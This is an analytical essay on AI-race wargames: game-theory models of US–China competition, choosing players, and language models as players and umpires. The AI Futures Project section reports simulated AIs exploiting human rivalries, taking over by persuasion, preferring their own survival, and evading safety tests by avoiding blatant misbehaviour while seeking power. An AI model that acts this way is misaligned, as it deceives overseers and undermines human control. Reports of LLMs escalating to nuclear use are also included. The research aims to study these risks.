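Game theorists study the same choices using equations instead of players, so anyone can see which assumption produces the result. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that each choose between a careful approach and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The countries choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI. The winner receives a payoff of A and the other country receives B.

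If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c from the shared danger, which could include misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains G = (0.5 − x) × (A − B) from its better chance of winning, and loses c.

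When G is larger than c, each country does best to accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger than G, mutual care becomes stable, but so does mutual acceleration, and the countries have a coordination problem. In the following example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so G is 16:

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 25 |
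|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 51 for that country, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

A large shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even with c = 25, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, since 35 is better than 19. Being careful is the better choice only when q, the chance that the rival will be careful, is greater than G ÷ c, or 64 per cent in this example. Inspections could raise q, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

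However, countries may find it very difficult to agree on inspections. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and so closely integrated that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that enforces visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. This could make some military uses easier to monitor, but it wouldn't reveal whether a company was neglecting safety to reach AGI sooner.

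Abraham and colleagues also extend the race over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each can promise to be careful for as long as the other is, and to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. Suppose that c = 10, for which cooperation fails in the single-round game, and that a round without AGI gives each country 5 if both are careful and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 8. By their formula, cooperation then holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 58 per cent. Above that, the race is likely to end too soon for the threat of punishment to outweigh the gain from cheating. A briefing that AGI is 12 months away therefore weakens the case for cooperation in the model, as it does among players in an exercise.

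*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that when the United States and China play only once, the equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. This seems to count against MAIM, whose supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will make carrying it out unnecessary. But a one-shot prisoner's dilemma isn't a fair test of that hope, because neither side sees the other's move before choosing and so can't reserve its sabotage for a rival that crosses a line.

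Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs. Each makes the competition more unstable. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play can support cooperation. One possible reason for the difference is that a threat to punish cheating later is a weak deterrent if the cheater may by then have disabled the other side's programme or acquired a decisive weapon. In both models, a sufficiently serious danger to both countries could restore cooperation. In Root's final version, this danger comes from risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

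Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Abraham and colleagues' model would support a strong version of this claim only if its assumptions changed. In their model, the first country to accelerate creates all the danger, so the second can accelerate without adding any. They acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. If it added more than 16 in the example above, and the first racer's danger also exceeded 16, each country would do best to be careful whatever its rival did. Whether restraint is rational therefore depends on how much danger each racer creates, which is a question about AI safety that game theory can't answer.

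Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries in their model have the same information and perceive the risks and benefits in the same way. They list this among the model's limitations, and it is a serious one for studying preventive attack. The critics of MAIM worry that a government might misread its rival, which can't happen when everyone knows the payoffs and the odds. People in a game can and do misread each other, so a game is the better tool for studying that risk.

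### A game that could test the threat

An organiser could test some of the claims about MAIM by having an American and a Chinese team play over several turns. In half of the runs, the teams would start with an agreed red line, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and inspectors would report whether both sides were keeping to it. In the other half, they would know only that each side had threatened sabotage. Supporters of MAIM should expect less racing and fewer attacks in the runs with a red line. In some runs of each kind, the organiser would introduce a false alarm, in which early intelligence wrongly suggests that the rival is about to reach superintelligence. Critics mainly fear that a false alarm like this would lead to an attack.

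Before each decision, the players would privately write down their estimates of p, s, L and C. This would show the organisers whether a group attacked because it expected lasting dominance or because it thought sabotage had few drawbacks. Some groups would probably attack even when their estimates implied that they shouldn't, which would suggest that something outside the formula, such as fear of blame for doing nothing, was affecting the decision. The players should also be free to propose inspections, leak information or offer a deal, because otherwise the exercise would assume that sabotage is the only alternative to racing.

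Such a game could show that a threat fails often, but it could not easily show that one is safe. Detecting a very large difference would take 23 runs in each of the two conditions, as calculated earlier, or 46 in total. If every run contained one false alarm, and each false alarm had the 2 per cent chance of a mistaken attack used above, the organisers would have about a 39 per cent chance of seeing no mistaken attacks. Yet the same error rate would make a mistaken attack very likely over five years of monthly reviews.

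## Choosing who plays, and who plays the rival

The organiser first has to decide which governments, companies and other actors need players. A game about sabotage threats between Washington and Beijing, for example, needs an American team and a Chinese one. The organiser usually has to fill both with whoever can come. Few of these people have advised a president, and even fewer have worked for the Chinese government.

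### Which actors get a seat

If nobody plays an actor, the scenario's author or the facilitator decides everything it does. In RAND's crisis meetings, participants play only the American cabinet, while Intelligence Rising usually has teams for two governments and two companies. None of those four teams represents investors, though an AI company that regularly needs to raise money can't ignore them. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* sketches a larger game for about 40 people, with roles for venture capitalists and the Chinese government.

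Adding players leaves less time for each negotiation. Four teams can form six pairs, 12 players can form 66, and 40 can form 780. With 12 players, a 30-minute round gives each player less than three minutes with each of the others. If no deal emerges, the organiser can't easily tell whether the players rejected a deal or never discussed one.

Having a seat in the game doesn't guarantee influence either. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, held in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisers assigned roles by expertise, but moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside. This may be a realistic warning to campaigners, but a scenario dominated by great-power conflict would probably push aside almost any other cause too. In a game about a rival's AI gain, the organiser could reserve seats for actors who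 might block or change the response, such as Taiwan's government if the Americans are likely to restrict chips.

### Officials and analysts in one scenario

Even when a game has the right roles, the players may have little experience of them. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is a useful case because Smith and colleagues published the make-up of each of its four runs:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
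|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Officials as a share of the group | 14% | 23% | 8% | 100% | 34% |

Principals are the senior leaders who take part in such meetings or have done so. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. But 11 of the officials played in the last run, which had no analysts. In the other three runs, analysts outnumbered officials by more than three to one.

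The changing mix of players makes some of the findings more convincing. In all four runs, players asked who was behind the attack, whether more attacks would follow, and whether the government could shut down vulnerable robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale. A group of officials and a group of mostly junior analysts both raised these questions, so they don't seem specific to one profession. Real officials facing a similar attack would probably ask them too.

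A claim that officials prefer a particular response would be much harder to defend. Only one group consisted entirely of officials, and it counts as one result. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs, which could explain a difference between that group and the others. Patterns across runs could also be coincidental. In two runs, for example, the players discussed how the public would react. Even if these were the two runs with the most officials, that match would happen by chance one time in six.

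RAND would need about 23 groups from each profession to detect even a very large difference between the two, as calculated earlier. With 11 people per group, that would take 253 officials and 253 analysts.

The officials who came may also differ from those who didn't. RAND started with offices that work on AI policy and added agencies with important national security responsibilities that AGI might affect. It then followed up recommendations and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Smith and colleagues sensibly wanted to bring technical experts and non-technical policymakers together, but even the non-technical ones were interested in the subject. A real committee might include a Treasury Secretary who had barely thought about AI before the meeting. RAND also scheduled runs for dates when it could count on at least ten people from varied backgrounds, so busy officials were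 less likely to take part.

A senior player may never have done the job they are asked to play. Three of the groups included at least one principal, but Smith and colleagues report that principals played roles they knew first-hand in only two groups. Someone who has helped to run the Treasury knows which sanctions it can impose the same day and which need weeks of legal work. If that person plays the Secretary of State, much of that knowledge goes unused, though the other players may still defer to them.

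### Whether experience changes decisions

Organisers need to worry less about who plays if officials and other people make much the same decisions. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that the effects differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12 per cent. Kertzer also found that elites and citizens had similar attitudes to foreign policy once he allowed for demographics.

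Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) concludes that elites argue from class and demographic biases, not from expertise. This goes further than the abstract it quotes, in which Kertzer attributes many, but not all, of the gaps in political attitudes between elites and the public to the composition of the two groups.

Kertzer's result suggests that analysts can often stand in for officials in a game that tests how a change in the briefing affects decisions, but they may be poor substitutes if the organiser wants to know what officials would decide. Suppose that news of a permanent Chinese lead raises support for sabotage from 30 to 50 per cent among analysts and from 60 to 80 per cent among officials. The news has the same effect on both groups, but most officials would have supported sabotage without it. Because Kertzer made so many comparisons, he also had to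 use a strict statistical test, which could easily have missed smaller differences. His result doesn't show how a committee would handle an AI crisis, in which technical knowledge might matter more than in ordinary foreign policy.

Officials also have weaknesses as players. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2019) warns that even military officers have psychological biases and face bureaucratic pressures, which affect how people design, play and analyse games. An official who plays their own job may defend their department's usual position because colleagues are watching. Officials do the same in real meetings, so this could make the game more realistic, but it is unhelpful when the game is meant to produce new ideas.

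A team's attitudes can also matter when all its members are experts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game about a Taiwan Strait crisis, played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the first move, each team recommended a response to a stand-off between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats, including rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, regardless of what the team had recommended. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and, in the second move, whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo.

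Teams that acted aggressively in the first move had a 94 per cent chance of doing so again in the second, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had first tried to calm things down. The second briefing didn't depend on a team's earlier choices, so the gap probably reflects the people on the teams. The accuracy of the weapon and the training of the crew had no detectable effect, but with only about 24 teams on each side of these comparisons, the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't very large. Still, an organiser who invites three groups should probably find out beforehand how hawkish the players are and spread the hawks across the groups.

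The Hoover Institution designed a maritime crisis game to separate the effects of expertise, beliefs, gender and group dynamics. Players took surveys and made decisions in teams. An AI exercise could similarly ask each player in private, before the briefing, whether they expect the first country with AGI to keep its lead.

China's behaviour, which the researchers had written in advance, did affect what the teams in the Taiwan Strait game chose. A person who plays China decides how threatening it is, and so strongly influences what the American team does.

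### Playing China from outside

When Americans or Europeans play China, they may assume that its leaders see the world as they do. Intelligence analysts call this error mirror-imaging. An American playing China might accept inspections of Chinese data centres in return for chips because the exchange looks fair, while a real Chinese leader might reject it because inspectors could be spies. A player who thinks of Beijing as the enemy may make the opposite mistake and play it as more ruthless than it is. If the American team shares the player's assumptions, it will find either version of China believable, and nobody at the table may notice the mistake.

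Good replacements are hard to find. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, from the emergency-response group Sentinel, describes the problems of an AI game run without software. The game's organisers have no experts to play the Chinese government, and sometimes none to play the American one. Players forget important possibilities or don't know which actions are reasonable. Sentinel wants to fill such gaps with software.

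Intelligence Rising had a related problem, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their players largely from groups already interested in the risks of AI. It isn't obvious which way this biased the results. Someone who has read a lot about AI escaping human control might play a more careful Beijing than the real one, which could help explain why players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. But the same person may also expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and so make Beijing race harder than a leadership that sees AI mainly as a way to improve its factories.

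The facilitators also noticed that Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, which the game can require after an election. These players presumably knew both parties fairly well, so a lack of knowledge was probably not the main obstacle. An American who plays a Chinese leader may find it easier to set party loyalties aside, but will know much less about the job.

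Organisers can at least solve the party problem easily, by replacing the president's player after the election. They can find suitable people in both parties. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* cites five exercises that Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice organised to test how well American institutions would withstand an authoritarian president. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents, some of whom had served in the first Trump administration.

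Finding people who have served in Beijing is much harder. It is unclear whether anyone has held a comparable AI exercise in China or with serving Chinese officials. A Chinese academic would probably play the role better than an American generalist, because they would know more about how the ministries compete and what the leaders have promised. But they wouldn't know what the leadership would do in secret, and might avoid any move that sounded like criticism or a leak. Serving American officials would have similar reasons to be careful in front of Chinese guests.

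Two institutes, one in each country, could get around some of this by separately running the same scenario with their own nationals in every role, then comparing how each group played the other side. If Americans playing Beijing kept accepting a deal that Chinese players in the same role refused, that would be fairly good evidence of mirror-imaging. It could give American planners a reason not to rely on the deal, though it wouldn't show what Xi Jinping would do.

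The organiser also has to tell the person playing the rival whether to do what Beijing probably would do or whatever would work best. The first instruction suits a game about how a crisis might unfold, and depends on the player knowing China well. The second is better for finding weaknesses in an American plan, because a weakness is worth fixing even if Beijing might not think of exploiting it. The organiser learns very little if a plan succeeds only against a rival who behaves like an American official.

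### Giving the AI a seat

In RAND's scenarios, the AI follows a script. The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency never communicate with anyone, and players had to guess at their goals. Players told the organisers that they needed to better understand the agents' psychology and how to communicate with them. In an exercise from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a person plays the AI, so players can ask it about its goals directly.

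*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* lists the American president, China and the head of a leading AI company as example roles. Players have also represented other AI companies, Europe and the AI safety community. One of the organisers facilitates, and AI improves at the pace described in *AI 2027*, where it becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The team hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version, perhaps with language models in the other roles.

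Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI at a table of about a dozen people. One person played the president's chief of staff, and another played the entire safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable, including at training even more powerful AI. He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity.

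The dice represent the organisers' view that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably behave as its developers want. The AI's possible goals are good, bad or mixed, so a player who has read *AI 2027* can't assume that the AI is an enemy. But the organisers set the odds. If two-thirds of the possible rolls produce a dangerous AI, a long series of disasters may reflect little more than those odds.

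Adler notes that a real superintelligence could probably make better plans than his. This should make the game too easy for the humans. But it can also be too hard for them, because the facilitator has to judge whether an AI's attempts at persuasion work, and may overrate them. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher who played in two of the games, found that AIs could in effect take over by persuasion quite early, but he wasn't sure that real ones would be so persuasive.

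Whoever plays the AI also has unusual access to the other players. Kwa reports that beyond a certain level of AI capability, every strategically important person needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between humans to advance their own goals. One participant could therefore advise several rival teams at once, so an ingenious player in this role may affect the outcome more than a change of president would.

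A single player also has to play many AIs, which might have different goals. In one of Kwa's games, the player gave AIs different instructions from their operators, and these AIs often came into conflict. There were notionally thousands or millions of factions, but the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. If computing power were spread more evenly, one person could hardly play them all.

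### Two cautious governments

In the first of Kwa's games, the US government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The setup resembled the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay, so a game in which the pause succeeds supports its own proposal, which is a reason to want other organisers to repeat the game.

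In the second game, China's government was the competent and worried one this time. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as the organisers expect their real counterparts would. China failed to secure a pause, and the AIs won easily. The American companies' safety tests missed the danger because they mainly checked for blatant misbehaviour, and the AI avoided this while still aiming to gain power.

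Kwa attributes China's failure to its weaker bargaining position. The United States had far more computing power and international influence, so it could refuse a deal and still expect to win the race. China had also lacked influence in the first game, when it couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its alternative to the American proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

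A rough bargaining calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100, and both governments expect a race to give the United States 90 and China 10. The cautious government believes there is a 40 per cent chance that AIs will take over in a race and a 10 per cent chance under an agreement, and that a takeover would leave both countries with nothing. The other government ignores this risk.

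| Cautious government | The United States wants a share above | China wants a share above | Shares for China that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 10 | 10 to 40 |
| China | 90 | 6.7 | 6.7 to 10 |

When the United States is cautious, it values a race at 0.6 × 90 = 54, the same as a share of 60 under an agreement (0.9 × 60). It can therefore offer China up to four times what China expects from a race. When only China is cautious, the United States still wants more than 90, so China can get at most the 10 it would have after losing, and a Chinese government that finds American dominance unacceptable has no reason to sign.

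The bargaining gap in this example comes from the 90 to 10 split, which a scenario's author largely sets by deciding who has the chips. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks China's player could have been bolder, for instance by pushing harder for a deal early on. He agrees that China's position was difficult, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. An early push could have helped if it had convinced Washington that the danger was real. In the calculation, an American government that accepted China's estimates of the risk would settle for anything above 60, and China could get up to 40.

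Each of these was a single game. If the humans had an even chance of winning regardless of which government was cautious, a win followed by a loss would happen a quarter of the time. The two games may also have differed in the AI's goals and in how well people played. To test Kokotajlo's objection, the organisers could repeat the game with the same AI goals and starting position but different people playing China, and ask half of them to press for a deal in the first round. If those players failed as often as the others, the American advantage in computing power would be the more likely explanation.

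## Using language models as players and umpires

Few organisers can find enough people to repeat a game dozens of times, or even one player who knows how Beijing makes decisions. Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to solve both problems. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a program in which language models play open-ended games, and tried it on a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. The program finished a game in under a minute on a consumer graphics chip, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. At that speed, the 46 runs needed to detect a very large difference would take less than an hour.

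### Three jobs for a model

In Snow Globe, each player is a language model that receives the scenario, a record of the game so far, a description of its character and a question about what it does next. Once every player has answered, a model acting as umpire combines the plans into a story of what happens over the next month. Hogan and Brennen got events that no leader had ordered, such as riots, by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the umpire's instructions.

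A model can therefore stand in for the officials whose decisions the organiser wants to study, play the rival, or umpire. Each job needs its own evidence that the model can do it:

| Job | What the organiser needs | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in for officials | The choices that officials would make | Give officials and the model the same briefing and compare their choices |
| Playing the rival | Moves the rival would probably make, or moves that expose a plan's weaknesses | Have specialists rate the moves of the model and of human players without knowing which are which, or count the weaknesses each finds |
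| Umpiring | Plausible and consistent outcomes | Submit the same moves many times and compare the rulings with those of human experts |

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) likewise recommends testing AI for foreign policy one task at a time and having practitioners validate the results. A model might write a convincing Chinese ultimatum but be unable to estimate how often cyberattacks on data centres succeed.

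Umpiring is probably the hardest of the three. Hogan and Brennen report that when their umpire did badly, it usually repeated itself from move to move or made up plans the players had never proposed. If an American team orders sanctions and the umpire writes that the team also sent an aircraft carrier, Beijing's next move may be a response to the carrier.

### A war game for two House committees

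On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a game for lawmakers from the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. The lawmakers played American officials and advisers, and CSIS's AI agent, Red Kraken, played Beijing. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), one purpose of the game was to examine what it would mean for homeland security if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its skill at cyberattacks.

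Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes the game's scenario from a summary given to reporters, who had to leave before play began. In the summer of 2027, a huge Chinese military exercise effectively quarantines Taiwan. American intelligence then suspects that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The players had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

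According to CSIS, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five were newer weak points, such as logistics software and sensors. A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the other side. In the first of three moves, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. In the second, it also attacked commercial logistics services that the Americans had left exposed. In the third, it attacked undefended AI-enabled logistics software, including the data used to schedule and route cargo.

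The game's rules alone could explain much of what the agent did, although CSIS concludes that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. If each side has 20 tokens (an invented number) and the attacker sees the defence first, defenders who spread their tokens evenly have two on each target, and the attacker can win four targets with five tokens each. No other arrangement does better for the defenders. A program that simply attacked wherever the defence was thinnest would also have moved towards the unprotected targets. CSIS trained its agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It could find out what this training added by comparing the agent with such a program and with a team of China specialists.

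The game also couldn't show what difference AI as capable as Mythos would make. That would require comparing runs in which China has such a model with runs in which it doesn't, and CSIS describes only one run, under token rules that include nothing about how capable China's AI is. The agent chose targets but didn't have to break into anything, so the result isn't evidence of how well real ports would withstand an attack. The lawmakers practiced setting priorities with too few resources, and perhaps got a better idea of how much the military depends on commercial shipping software.

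Before the game, Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, told the players that China was three to five months behind in AI. In the committee's statement afterwards, he said that China was "no longer months behind us" and that the United States should gain a decisive lead. The published rules include no way to measure the gap, so the game can't be the evidence for either claim.

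CSIS wants Congress to fund more games of this kind and to test draft laws against an AI opponent, with help from think tanks like itself. It has an obvious interest in this recommendation, and a single game is very little evidence for it.

### How closely models match experts

The best comparison with human players is still the Taiwan Strait experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which 48 teams of national security experts dealt with a stand-off and then a misfiring AI-enabled weapon. The researchers gave the same game to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and simulated 80 games for each set-up. In each game, a single model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote out the team's discussion, and chose from the same 21 actions as the experts.

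The models did fairly well overall. Experts and models alike responded to whether China wanted to escalate, and neither responded detectably to the accuracy of the weapon. On individual actions the match was much looser:

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Chance of aggression in the second move after a calming first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
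| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

The oldest model matched the experts on the most actions, but GPT-4 came closest to them in how it behaved from one move to the next. An organiser who wants the most human model would have to decide which matters more. The matches are also weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because a match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. If experts chose an action 40 per cent of the time and a model chose it 60 per cent of the time, a comparison of 48 teams with 80 simulated games would fail to detect the difference about four times in ten.

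The models also differed from each other. GPT-3.5 chose more often than the newer two to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically. GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended to use it only for targeting. The researchers then tested the effect of including the President's priorities in the briefing: in order, protecting American service members, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, while the only change in GPT-4 was that it held fire less often.

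When the models wrote out a discussion before deciding, they chose more aggressive actions than when they stated the team's decision directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but all three models also chose more actions in total, which took them further away. The discussions were poor, as the simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised that they had to discuss the problem to reach agreement.

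Who the players were had no detectable effect on the models' decisions, which is the most damaging finding for anyone who wants to simulate particular officials. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the team's decisions.

Snow Globe produced a different result. Hogan and Brennen simulated a dispute between two fictional countries and made each leader either a dove or a hawk. War broke out in one of 20 runs with two doves, four of 20 with one of each, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. A difference as large as that between one and four would arise by chance about a third of the time, but the jump to 14 is clearly real. However, the hawks' descriptions told them to pursue their goals even if this meant starting a war. The result therefore shows that a model can follow an instruction about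 war, which is easier than working out how a cautious former diplomat would behave.

These models are now several generations old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to hold more realistic discussions. The experiment is most useful today as a method for testing newer models. An organiser who wants to replace officials with a newer model should give it a game that officials have already played and compare the results action by action.

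### What makes a model escalate

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Across 21 games, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games.

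Deadlines strongly affected which models won. Against the other two models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to three-quarters. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the exact rates mean little. But someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it passive, and been badly surprised by how it acted when it faced defeat by a set date. Games about a rival's AI progress often have a deadline, such as 12 months to AGI. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne didn't use the top versions of the models.

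League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar escalation when they ran their own game. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with AI players on both sides. In the first, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

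Each version had only a few runs, so this is only suggestive. It still offers an alternative to the explanation that Panda and Reddie prefer. They think models escalate because their training text is full of writing about threats and resolve, with much less about how to back down or live with defeat. The evidence on later training is mixed. According to Panda and Reddie, Payne suspects that training on people's ratings of answers makes models more prone to escalate. But in a study of five models summarised by Stanford HAI, a research institute, the most escalatory model was the only one that hadn't had this training.

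League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in two ways. Its players could start without assigned goals, and they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. To separate the effects of these differences, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of one model, varying whether players get goals and whether they get a menu. If nuclear use depended mainly on assigned goals, earlier studies would have measured the effects of game design more than the models' own tendencies. The answer matters to designers of AI race games because telling a model that plays Beijing to reach AGI first may be enough to make it play aggressively, much as formal victory conditions may have encouraged people to race in Intelligence Rising.

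Even the wording of a prompt can change a model's response. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same nuclear decision and varies only the wording. Every model receives the same nine rounds of history and decides the tenth, so its own earlier choices can't explain differences in its responses. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine answered when the prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give a government that asked directly.

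### A model as Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the most detailed recent test of a language model as a rival, a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025 with 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then, played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and it played out over five turns covering about 24 hours.

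The institute instructed the model to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, then produce a single national decision each turn. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia found its behaviour coherent and often realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic crude exports and staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. In response, some NATO players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the argument in public.

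The specialists also thought this Russia was too logical. It did not make direct nuclear threats, use personal contact between heads of state or react out of proportion. Wolfe traces this partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation and contained nothing about Putin's personality or his fear of humiliation. The model also sometimes seemed to be following a schedule. For example, the rules gave the defence ministry more influence after a NATO attack, but not enough to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

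The model explained too little about why it chose one action over another, which made Russia's intentions hard to interpret. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which didn't seem to serve any Russian goal. The instructions had asked for a short rationale but not for the alternatives it had considered. Wolfe recommends asking for these in future, along with a clear objective for the whole game. The extra text would help the organisers, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

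Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, while this one never made a direct nuclear threat. Whether a model is too aggressive or too restrained seems to depend on the model, the goals and the scoring rules, so an organiser can't correct for a general "AI bias" by assuming that models are too aggressive.

Wolfe says the AI created the kind of difficult choices that a human rival team would produce, but the game had no human rival team for comparison. The National Security Institute had used a parallel design before, in *Artificial Instinct* (2024), where a human committee and a GPT-4 committee managed the same Taiwan crisis. If Russia specialists had played Moscow in a second run of the Arctic game, outside judges could have tried to identify which Russia was played by the AI.

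### Whether the results should reach policymakers

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin worries that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. The argument follows *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed earlier work on such games.

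Matlin names five ways for these games to fail. In a game about an AI race, they might look like this:

- Decision laundering. Officials who already want to sabotage a Chinese data centre run a game that supports the idea, then present the choice as the computer's. The Japanese navy used rigged games in much the same way before Midway.
- Adjudication opacity. The umpire rules that the sabotage delays China by eight months, and nobody can establish why it wasn't two.
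- Role collapse. The model playing Beijing slips out of character and reasons like an American policy analyst.
- Escalation through adjudication. The Americans order a limited cyberattack, and the umpire's story adds a blackout, deaths and a Chinese mobilisation that no player chose.
- Failure of strategic imagination. The models stick to familiar moves such as export controls and summits, so the game never produces the surprising idea that would have justified holding it.

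Some of these problems have already appeared in practice. Snow Globe's umpire has made up players' plans, and the Arctic model's explanations were poor. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. A model playing an AI race has no such history to repeat, but it could reproduce the scenario in *AI 2027*, which may well be in its training data.

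Matlin thinks the proper use of open-ended games today is to stress-test AI agents that could influence decisions. A game can expose an agent's failures, but an agent that passes isn't necessarily safe. Umpires are easier to audit because an organiser can keep the moves fixed. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) used AI referees in an exercise whose submissions all came from a fixed script. Its author runs a wargaming consultancy that could profit from wider use of the methods. For an AI race, a script could have Washington sabotage Beijing, then Beijing sabotage Washington under identical conditions. An umpire that gave the two attacks different odds of success would be biased.

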